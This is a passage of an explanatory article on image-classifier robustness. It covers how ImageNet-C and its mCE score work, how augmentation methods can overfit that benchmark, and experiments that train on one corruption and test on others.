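# Overfitting to image corruption benchmarks and tests on held-out corruptions

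## What ImageNet-C measures and how a method can fit it too closely

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled photographs by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the networks' answers match the labels. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They usually measure success by accuracy on the validation images, which are ImageNet photographs not used in training.

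A classifier that does well on clean photographs can do badly on slightly damaged ones. A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur or heavy compression, that leaves its subject recognisable. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that modern classifiers have an error of 22% on ordinary ImageNet test images and 64% on corrupted copies of them.

The usual remedy is augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images but keeps their labels. Flipping and cropping have long been routine. The reason to go further, according to Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, is that corruptions affect colour, texture and geometry but not what the picture is of. A network that meets many random changes of that sort during training should learn to disregard them. Augmentation also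 needs no new photographs or network design.

A method has overfitted to a test set when its score there rises without a matching rise elsewhere. This is a concern for image corruptions because researchers since 2019 have mostly measured progress on a single fixed set, ImageNet-C. That makes it hard to tell whether a network has become tolerant of corruption in general or only of the corruptions in that set.

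### The fifteen corruptions

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by running fifteen corruption programs over the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups, each with one extra corruption that researchers can use to check their work before the final test.

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra validation corruption |
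|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturate (more or less colour) |

Most of these corruptions imitate a recognisable fault. Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a low-light picture, shot noise imitates the effect of light arriving at random, and impulse noise imitates bit errors. ImageNet-C classes brightness as weather because it varies with daylight. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small patches of the image.

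Each corruption comes at five severities, from barely noticeable to nearly destructive, which makes 75 combinations. Where possible, the programs also vary the effect, such as the pattern of fog, from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has a little JPEG damage. Some later researchers compute the corruptions in memory to avoid the extra compression, and their scores are not quite comparable with the rest. Applying the same procedure to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images, gives CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, on which experiments take much less compute.

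### The score

The usual summary figure is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and let $A_{s,c}$ be the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a fixed yardstick. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{E_{1,c}+E_{2,c}+E_{3,c}+E_{4,c}+E_{5,c}}{A_{1,c}+A_{2,c}+A_{3,c}+A_{4,c}+A_{5,c}}$$

and the mCE is the average of the fifteen values of $\mathrm{CE}_c$, normally multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

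A hypothetical classifier gets 40, 50, 62, 74 and 84% of images wrong at the five severities of Gaussian noise, which adds up to 310. AlexNet's real error on Gaussian noise averages 88.6%, or 443 over the five severities, so the classifier's corruption error is 310/443, about 70%. If the classifier averages 33.9% error under brightness changes, where AlexNet averages 56.5%, its corruption error there is 60%. If it averages 48.6% under JPEG compression, where AlexNet averages 60.7%, its corruption error there is 80%. If these three corruptions were the whole benchmark, the classifier's mCE would be the mean of the three corruption errors, 70%.

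Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. The division also determines how much an improvement on one corruption counts relative to another. Cutting error by five percentage points lowers the corruption error by almost 9 points under brightness but by less than 6 under Gaussian noise.

A classifier can also get a low mCE just by being accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from every term in the numerator and denominator to measure how much a classifier's error rises under corruption. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network used in most of this research, has an mCE of 76.7, much better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. By this measure, several years of better networks had added hardly any robustness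 beyond what came with higher accuracy. Researchers still usually quote the plain mCE.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier copes with corruptions it has not met. People do this easily, for example with a new Instagram filter, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. They discourage training on the fifteen test corruptions because doing so "would cause researchers to overestimate a model's robustness", and they ask researchers who do it to say so clearly. Someone who knows the test contains fog can add fog to the training images, and the network will then do well on fog. Mintun and colleagues call this a trivial adaptation to the test, since it gives no reason to expect the network to cope with glare or a scratched lens.

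The ImageNet-C protocol allows researchers to train on any additional images and on distortions other than the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich give uniform noise as an example. Uniform noise and Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions, both add an independent random amount to every pixel and differ only in how they draw that amount. So a researcher can follow the protocol while training on a distortion very similar to a test corruption.

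### The augmentation methods that recur

Six methods appear again and again in the studies of this problem.

- **Stylized-ImageNet**, from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, replaces the texture of each training image with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that the network has to rely on shape.
- **AutoAugment**, from Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, searches automatically for the mixture of simple operations, such as rotation and shearing, that gives the highest validation accuracy.
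- **Patch Gaussian**, from Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of the image.
- **AugMix** runs an image through several short chains of random operations, blends the results with the original, and trains the network to give similar answers for the original and the blends.
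- **ANT** (adversarial noise training), from Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trains a small second network to generate the noise that most raises the classifier's error, while the classifier trains against that noise.
- **DeepAugment**, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, passes each image through a network built for compression or for sharpening, disturbs that network's internal workings at random, and trains the classifier on the distorted output.

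*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) still compares newer methods with AugMix, DeepAugment and style augmentation. Such methods do much better on ImageNet-C than plain training. On the ResNet-50 leaderboard in the benchmark's code repository, where lower scores are better, the plain network scores 76.7, Stylized-ImageNet 69.3, AugMix 65.3, ANT 63, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix 53.6.

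Small gaps on that list deserve little weight, because the mCE reported for a plain ResNet-50 varies by about five points between papers, more than the gap between ANT and AugMix. It is 76.7 in the original benchmark paper, 75.3 in the Patch Gaussian paper and 80.6 in the AugMix paper. This variation is far too small to explain the drop from 76.7 to 53.6, but general robustness is only one possible cause of that drop.

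### How a method can fit the benchmark without breaking the rule

Mintun and colleagues suggest thinking of the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are then small, because ImageNet-C has many photographs but only fifteen types of corruption, and several augmentation methods draw on about ten basic operations. Three things can raise a method's score on these fifteen corruptions without raising it on fifteen new ones.

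**Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions.** Researchers usually reduce overlap with the test corruptions by removing matching operations from their augmentations. For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the picture), and they used no noise or blur. This leaves similar operations in place. Rusak and colleagues pointed out that posterize, an AugMix operation that reduces the number of colour levels, produces images that look like JPEG damage. Mintun and colleagues found that overlaying shifted copies of an image, which looks like blur, lowers the error on motion blur. Lopes and colleagues removed contrast and a colour step from AutoAugment before testing it, but called the process "imperfect" because the many remaining operations could still be correlated with the corruptions.

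Rusak and colleagues dealt with the overlap more openly than most. They put a score in brackets whenever the training had included a test corruption, and they reported accuracy a second time with the three noise corruptions left out. The second column changes the picture considerably (ResNet-50, accuracy in percent, higher is better):

| Training | All 15 corruptions | Gain over plain | Without the 3 noise types | Gain over plain |
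|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39.2 | – | 42.3 | – |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 9.1 | 50.4 | 8.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 10.2 | 47.1 | 4.8 |
| ANT, 3×3 version | 50.4 | 11.2 | 47.0 | 4.7 |

Training with Gaussian noise beats AugMix on the full benchmark but loses to it by more than three points when the noise types are excluded. It still gains 4.8 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions, so it helps with more than noise, but that is less than half of its improvement on the full benchmark. The 3×3 version of ANT generates noise in which neighbouring pixels are related. Rusak and colleagues did not put its score in brackets, arguing that this noise differs enough from the benchmark's own. The table gives little support for that argument, since excluding the noise types shrinks ANT's gain just as much as the gain from Gaussian noise.

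**Training data that already contain the corruptions.** Many pictures posted online are grainy, blurred, filtered or repeatedly compressed. A network trained on hundreds of millions of them may already have trained on many of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, which the protocol permits. In Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, one network labels 300 million unlabelled images, and a network at least as large then trains on those labels. Their largest network had an mCE of 42.5 without the extra images and 28.3 with them. They had not tuned the method for robustness and called the gain surprising.

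A gain like that has at least three possible explanations. The network may recognize objects better after training on so many more examples, the extra images may have contained similar corruptions, or the augmentations may have helped, since Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that theirs include brightness, contrast and sharpness. The mCE cannot separate these effects, and it would be hard to check 300 million images for blur.

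A similar case shows why the second explanation needs to be ruled out. The DeepAugment study by Hendrycks and colleagues tested classifiers on paintings, toys and embroidery depicting ImageNet objects. Pretraining on Instagram pictures could help, but the researchers discounted this result because Instagram already has such images, whereas ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude them. Pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection, with about ten times the labelled data, cut the error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The problem of training data already containing the kind of image being tested is worst for models trained on web-scale data, and *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark for those models.

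**Settings chosen by test score.** Every augmentation method has settings, such as the noise strength, the patch size or the number of operations in a chain. If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the best mCE, some of the improvement comes from the selection. Rusak and colleagues took nine candidate noise strengths "inspired by the noise variance in the ImageNet-C dataset", measured accuracy on ImageNet-C for each, and used the best one from then on. The AugMix paper has a milder case, in which Hendrycks and colleagues changed the strength of the Stylized-ImageNet effect because the new value lowered the mCE by 0.6. They also showed that AugMix's own score barely moves when its settings change, which limits how much anyone could gain by picking among them.

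Lopes and colleagues tried to avoid overfitting to the benchmark. They chose Patch Gaussian's settings by accuracy under Gaussian noise at six strengths, subject to a minimum accuracy on clean images, and argued that this prevented it. That is hard to accept as stated, since Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions. They also used it precisely because robustness to it correlates with a better mCE. The overfitting seems modest, however, because Patch Gaussian lowers the mCE of ResNet-50 by 3.9 points overall and by 2.7 with the noise types left out.

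The four validation corruptions let researchers tune their methods without using the fifteen test corruptions. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) uses them this way, but *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) treats all nineteen corruptions as the test set. Even when used only for tuning, the validation corruptions may offer limited protection against overfitting, because Mintun and colleagues judge them too similar to the other fifteen to represent unknown corruptions.

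### Two questions for the evidence

An improved mCE doesn't show whether the gain extends to synthetic corruptions, computed by a program from a clean image, that weren't used to train or tune the method. Experimenters can test this fairly cleanly by writing new corruption programs and keeping them out of training. An improved mCE also doesn't show whether the gain extends to real degradations, which arise when someone takes, processes or sends a photograph. This is harder to test, because a blurry photograph usually has no sharp version to compare it with and may differ from ImageNet's pictures in other ways too. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that the synthetic gains did carry over. By 2021, as Mintun and colleagues noted, another research group had reached the opposite conclusion from different images.

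## Training on one corruption and testing on others

The most direct way to find out whether tolerance of one corruption carries over to another is to train a network on the first and test it on the second. A researcher trains two networks identically, except that one also gets noisy images, and then tests both on blurred images. If the noise-trained network does reliably better on blur, the noise training caused the improvement. Leaderboard comparisons can't isolate this effect, because published methods differ in many ways at once. Since each corruption needs its own training run, experimenters have mostly used a handful of corruptions and often fewer image categories.

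### Fine-tuning on noise or blur

The early experiments used fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new images. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned one copy of VGG16, a 16-layer network, on images with Gaussian noise and another on images with Gaussian blur. They left half the images in every batch undamaged and corrupted the rest at random strengths. They measured each copy's accuracy at ten strengths of noise and ten of blur, and used the area under each accuracy curve as a score. A score of 1.00 would mean that the network classified every image correctly at every strength. The scores on 50 ImageNet categories were as follows.

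| Training images | Score on noise | Score on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Clean and noisy | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Each specialist gained at least 0.25 on its own corruption, while its score on the other changed by at most 0.03. The pattern held on three other image collections, where the largest gain on the untrained corruption was 0.05. A single network trained on both corruptions (last row) did nearly as well on each as the specialist for that corruption, so VGG16 had enough capacity to tolerate both.

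Dodge and Karam's remedy was to combine the specialists, using a small extra network to estimate how much weight each should get for a given image. The combination scored 0.78 and 0.68, slightly better than the single jointly trained network, but it only helps with corruptions that already have a specialist. They also tried letting the specialists share some layers. Sharing the late layers did not lower the average score on one collection (0.77, against 0.76 with no sharing), but sharing all the early, convolutional layers lowered it to 0.64. Most of the adjustment to a corruption therefore seems to happen in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, features that noise and blur alter in opposite ways.

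A year earlier, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) compared much more similar corruptions in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on different kinds of blur and tested it on the ImageNet validation images with all 1,000 categories. Defocus blur spreads each point into a disc, linear motion smears it along a straight line, and camera shake smears it along an irregular path. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

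| Test images | Original network | Trained on sharp and defocused | Trained on defocused only | Trained on sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Training on one type of blur can improve accuracy on another. Training on camera shake recovers most of the accuracy lost to defocus, and training on defocus recovers about half of the accuracy lost to camera shake. But defocus training made the network slightly worse on horizontal motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to the fact that defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while linear motion removes it in only one. Camera-shake training probably transferred better partly because it used 10,000 different random paths.

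The third column of figures shows that a network trained without clean images can fit one corruption so closely that it no longer recognises most ordinary pictures. Leaving out clean images raised accuracy on strong defocus by half a point but reduced accuracy on sharp photographs from 90.9% to 16.1%.

### The sixteen-category experiment

The best-known negative result comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which compared networks with people. ImageNet's labels include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which makes them awkward for this comparison, so the researchers merged some of the labels into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The study collected 82,880 answers across twelve kinds of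 distortion, with three to six people for each kind.

Three standard networks trained on ordinary photographs matched human volunteers at recognising images with minor colour changes. The volunteers did better on every other corruption tested, by a small margin on low contrast and by a large one on noise, blur and rotation.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on distorted images. They used three groups of ResNet-50 networks with 16 outputs, each trained from random weights on about a fifth of ImageNet's training images.

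- Nine trained on a single condition each: ordinary colour photographs, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which scrambles the image's wave components), rotation, uniform noise, or salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white).
- Nine trained on uniform noise, paired in all but one case with another condition, for 200 passes through the data instead of 100.
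- Two trained on eight of the nine conditions, one network without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise.

The networks trained on one distortion beat the volunteers on that distortion by a wide margin, which ruled out the explanation that such networks cannot recognise badly distorted pictures. They did poorly on the other distortions, scoring slightly better than the network trained on ordinary photographs in a few cases and worse in others. On uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, every network not trained on that type was close to guessing. This included the network trained on the other type, although the two look much alike to a person.

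Training on uniform noise and a second condition improved performance somewhat, including on a few distortions outside the training set. However, a network trained on uniform noise alone for 200 passes also beat one trained on it for 100, so much of the improvement may come from longer training.

The two networks trained on eight conditions are the most informative. Each reached high accuracy on all eight but got only 11 to 14% of images right under the noise type left out of training. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise gets over 70%. Dodge and Karam had shown that tolerance of noise does not bring tolerance of blur, which is not very surprising given how different they are. Here the networks trained on a wide range of distortions, including one closely related to the test noise, and still failed.

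It is less clear how far the result extends. The task had only sixteen categories, which made it easy enough that even heavily distorted images were still useful for training, and the most extreme figures come from two noise types at one intermediate strength. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distortions may not be enough to produce general robustness. They also noted that the volunteers had not seen most of these exact distortions before either, so general robustness must be possible in principle.

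### Noise training that did transfer

Two years later, Rusak and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on other corruptions, which the sixteen-category experiment had not found. Accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions rose by 4.8 points on average, but the change varied widely among them. The accuracies below are for ResNet-50, in percent, and the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

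| Corruption | Plain network | With Gaussian noise training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | +33 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | +32 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | +29 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | +11 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | +9 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | +8 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | +6 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | +6 |
| Elastic transformation | 45 | 50 | +5 |
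| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | +4 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | −2 |

The network more than doubled its accuracy on impulse noise without having trained on it. Impulse noise is ImageNet-C's colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so this result, in the top row, directly contradicts the sixteen-category experiment. Training on speckle noise, one of the benchmark's four validation corruptions, had a similar effect, raising accuracy from 24 to 49% on impulse noise and from 29 to 55% on Gaussian noise. Outside the noise group, the gains ranged from considerable to none, and accuracy on fog fell slightly. The leading explanation for this pattern is the frequency content of the corruptions, which a later section covers.

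Rusak and colleagues also trained a network with Gaussian noise at exactly the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses. It scored 64 to 67% on the three noise corruptions, compared with 57 to 59% for the network in the table, but 45.2% on the other twelve, compared with 47.1%. Over all fifteen corruptions, the two networks are practically tied, at 49.2 and 49.4%. Matching the test's noise more closely raised accuracy on the noise corruptions but lowered it on the others, a small example of overfitting to the benchmark that the overall average doesn't show.

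In the same study, training on one kind of change severely reduced accuracy on some others. Adversarial training fits a network to tiny changes calculated to mislead it. It lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 46% to 6% on fog and from 39% to 8% on contrast, but raised it from 45% to 53% on pixelation and from 27% to 31% on glass blur. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 15 points, which accounts for only part of the loss on fog and contrast.

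### Why the two results differ

Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues mainly to noise strength, saying that the earlier study used far stronger noise. At first sight, the figures don't support this. Geirhos and colleagues drew uniform noise from $-w$ to $w$, with $w$ at most 0.9. Such noise has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$, or at most 0.52, which is close to the 0.5 in the later study.

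The difference is that Geirhos and colleagues converted each image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding noise, which shrinks the differences between light and dark that make an object visible. Relative to the remaining contrast, the strongest noise has a standard deviation of about $0.52/0.3 = 1.7$. That is more than three times the noise in Rusak and colleagues' training and over four times the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which has a standard deviation of 0.38. The comparison is rough because both studies clip pixel values outside the permitted range. By this measure, three of the eight noise levels in the sixteen-category experiment exceed 0.5. The experiment's salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels.

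Converting images to low-contrast greyscale matters mainly because it makes a given amount of noise more destructive. The conversion alone does not explain the failure, because the training set of the networks trained on eight conditions still included one noise type, and its images were converted in the same way.

The studies also differ in the share of clean images used in training. Rusak and colleagues left half of every batch clean. In the sixteen-category experiment, the networks specialised in noise never trained on ordinary colour photographs, and for the two broadly trained networks such photographs were one condition out of eight. The blur experiments and a study by Ford and colleagues both show how much this can matter. According to Rusak and colleagues, Ford and colleagues added noise to every image, at a strength drawn at random from zero upwards, and got only a weak improvement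 on other corruptions.

Rusak and colleagues also started from a network trained on clean images and found that training from random weights, as Geirhos and colleagues had done, gave worse results. The tests differ too. ImageNet-C averages over five severities, some of them mild, and a partly adapted network can recover more when the corruption is mild.

Because the two studies differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive. Their results are compatible if transfer occurs at moderate noise strengths, in networks that keep training on clean images, and fails when the noise almost completely hides the image. Noise strength is the best-supported explanation, because Rusak and colleagues varied it while holding the rest of their method fixed and found that the benefit depended heavily on it.

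### The overlapping score

These experiments each compare a few corruptions differently, so it is hard to say whether, for example, noise and JPEG compression are closer to each other than defocus and camera shake are. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) turned the train-on-one, test-on-the-other design into a single number in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*.

They begin with a robustness score, which is a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For a network $m$ and a corruption $c$,

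$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The division keeps a network from looking robust just because it is accurate overall. A score of 1 means the corruption does no harm.

To compare corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, a researcher trains three copies of the same network: $m_1$ with $c_1$ in its training images, $m_2$ with $c_2$, and a standard copy $s$ with neither. The benefit that training on $c_1$ brings against $c_2$ is $R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{s}$. This raw gain is hard to interpret, because some corruptions leave much more room for improvement than others. Laugros and colleagues therefore divide it by the gain of the specialist, $R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{s}$. The ratio is 1 if training on $c_1$ protects against $c_2$ as well as training on $c_2$ itself does, and 0 if it does not protect at all. They calculate the same ratio in the other direction, take the average, and replace any negative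 result with zero:

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose the standard network has a robustness score of 0.5 on both corruptions, and a network trained on either corruption scores 0.9 on that corruption. The network trained on $c_1$ scores 0.7 on $c_2$, and the network trained on $c_2$ scores 0.6 on $c_1$. The ratios are $(0.7-0.5)/(0.9-0.5) = 0.5$ and $(0.6-0.5)/(0.9-0.5) = 0.25$. The overlapping score is their average, 0.375.

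The formula can also be applied to the blur experiments described above, with top-5 accuracy in place of ordinary accuracy. It gives about 0.66 for strong defocus and camera shake. Training on camera shake yields 81% of the specialist's gain on defocus, and training on defocus yields 52% of the specialist's gain on camera shake.

The score averages transfer in both directions, so it can hide differences between them. If training on one corruption gave half the specialist's benefit against a second, and training on the second did harm equal to half the specialist's benefit against the first, the ratios of 0.5 and −0.5 would average to zero. The ratios are also unstable for corruptions on which even a specialist gains little. If the specialist improves by only 0.02, a gain of 0.01 by the other network gives a ratio of 0.5, and random variation between training runs could easily produce a gain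 that small.

### Which corruptions overlap

Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for all 105 pairs of corruptions in ImageNet-C. They used ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet category, and corrupted half the images in each batch. To check that the results did not depend on one network design, they repeated the experiments with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which gave very similar patterns. The experiments required thirty trained models and took two weeks on one graphics processor. Full ImageNet has ten times as many categories, which helps explain why researchers keep experiments of this kind small.

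The three noise corruptions overlap strongly with each other, and the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap substantially as a group. This agrees with Rusak and colleagues, whose noise training helped most on glass blur, pixelation, JPEG and defocus. It fits less well with Dodge and Karam, who found almost no transfer between noise and blur. Severity may again explain the difference, since strong blur removes detail that noise training can hardly restore. Dodge and Karam tested blur up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and Vasiljevic and colleagues found that Gaussian blur of 8 pixels, on images of similar size, cut VGG-16's top-5 accuracy from 91% to 17%.

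If eight of a benchmark's fifteen corruptions respond to much the same training, a method that suits those eight gets credit for each of them in the average. Laugros and colleagues call such a benchmark unbalanced. To check whether ImageNet-C is one, they split it into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven, and looked up how four well-known robust versions of ResNet-50 did on each group. The figures are corruption errors, so lower is better. The last two columns give results on two new corruptions.

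| Model | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT, 3×3 version | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four improve more on the first group than on the second. The gap is largest for ANT, which gains 21 points on noise, blur and pixelation and 5 on the rest. About five-sixths of its total improvement in mCE comes from the eight corruptions in the first group. Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains directly to researchers measuring progress on an unbalanced benchmark. That is plausible, but the table is not enough to prove it, because ANT trains on noise and would do well on noise whatever the benchmark. The plain network also starts with a higher error on the first group, which leaves more room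 for improvement there.

The border and obstruction columns are stronger evidence. Laugros and colleagues wrote several new corruptions, including shearing, rain and a reduction in the number of pixel values, and calculated their overlap with all fifteen in ImageNet-C. Only two, border and obstruction, had no overlap with any of the fifteen. The border corruption paints a frame of one random shade around the picture, 10 to 45 pixels thick, which covers 17 to 64% of a 224×224 image. Obstruction places a square of one shade somewhere in the picture, covering 5 to 29% of it.

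Border and obstruction each score zero against every corruption in ImageNet-C, so doing well on that benchmark should not make a network more tolerant of them. The results matched this prediction. Stylized-ImageNet, ANT and DeepAugment all did worse than the plain network on both corruptions, by 3 to 9 points. AugMix was 3 points better on border and no different on obstruction. DeepAugment had the lowest errors of the five networks on ImageNet-C and the highest on the new corruptions.

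It is reasonable to expect little transfer between the ImageNet-C corruptions, which degrade what is visible, and a frame or a square, which hides part of the picture. But a sticker on a lens or a finger over its edge is a fairly common fault, and ImageNet-C has no corruption of that type. A more serious limit is that Laugros and colleagues singled out the frame and the square because they did not overlap. Their results show that a method can improve on the benchmark while getting worse at something else, but not how often that happens.

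### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most of the networks above are older designs. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) essentially repeated the noise-and-blur experiment on a newer one, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. ("Adversarial" in the title refers to ordinary noise and blur.) They fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 ImageNet images, each copy with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three severities, and tested them on 1,000 new images.

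Training on blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, with the strongest training blur giving the largest gain, and training on noise followed the same trend on noisy images. Gao and colleagues saw little or no change when they trained on one family and tested on the other, and accuracy on clean images also stayed about the same. The 2017 result therefore held for a modern architecture with large-scale pretraining. But the test set of 1,000 images is too small to rule out modest transfer. Chance alone can shift an accuracy by two or three points at that size, and Rusak and colleagues found an average gain of under five points outside the noise group.

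Gao and colleagues also looked for the source of the improvement using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features of a clean picture with those of its blurred copy and found them about as similar after blur training as before it. The training therefore seems to have improved the network's handling of blurred pictures without giving it a new, blur-tolerant representation of them, which would fit the lack of transfer.

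Other recent work trains on many corruptions and holds out a few for testing. *BIRD* (2025) trains "teacher" networks on all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, transfers their robustness to "student" networks, and tests the students on the four validation corruptions. The objection that these four are too similar to the other fifteen applies here. Rusak and colleagues found that training on speckle noise, one of the four, raised accuracy on the three ImageNet-C noises by 25 to 31 points, so training on those three should also help with speckle noise.

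*Family Matters* (2025) tests whether the benefits of test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it meets after training, carry over to new corruptions. The networks adapted to ten corruptions and were then tested on five others with no further adjustment. The methods compared all hide part of each image during adaptation. Hiding whole patches gave the lowest average error on the unseen corruptions, on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Hiding scattered pixels or only the fine detail left the networks close to guessing on every unseen corruption. The paper's explanation is that these networks had learned almost nothing transferable. A simpler possibility is that adaptation had damaged them generally, and their accuracy on clean images would help to tell the two apart.

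In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen network to bring its internal response to a corrupted picture closer to its response to a cleaner one. They derive an upper bound on the mismatch that remains at test time. The bound depends on the mismatch left after training and on the statistical difference between the training and test corruptions, so the guarantee weakens as the two sets of corruptions become less alike.

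Some researchers still train a separate network for each corruption. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) train separate networks for missing pixels, Gaussian noise and blur, teaching each to reproduce a standard network's response to the clean image. On 100 ImageNet categories with heavy noise, their noise network reaches 84.6% accuracy, against 82.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. They also test each network on stronger versions of its own corruption, where its accuracy falls but stays above that of the fine-tuned network. They list needing a separate network for each corruption as a limitation, and leave unknown and mixed corruptions to future work.

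## Image frequencies as an explanation of transfer between corruptions

Spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness and colour change across an image, may explain why training on noise helps with glass blur and pixelation but not with contrast or fog. A clear sky that fades slowly from dark to pale blue has a low spatial frequency, while fur, gravel and sharp edges have high ones. The Fourier transform splits any image into a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. An image 224 pixels wide can hold waves of up to 112 cycles across its width, since each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel.

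### Where the corruptions lie

To place a corruption on this scale, a researcher subtracts the original image from the corrupted one and measures which waves make up the difference. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, did this for the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. They also reduced each corruption to one number, the share of its energy at high frequencies:

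$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

$X$ is the original image, $C(X)$ is the corrupted image, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only fine detail. The score is near 0 for a corruption that changes only broad regions and near 1 for one that changes only fine detail.

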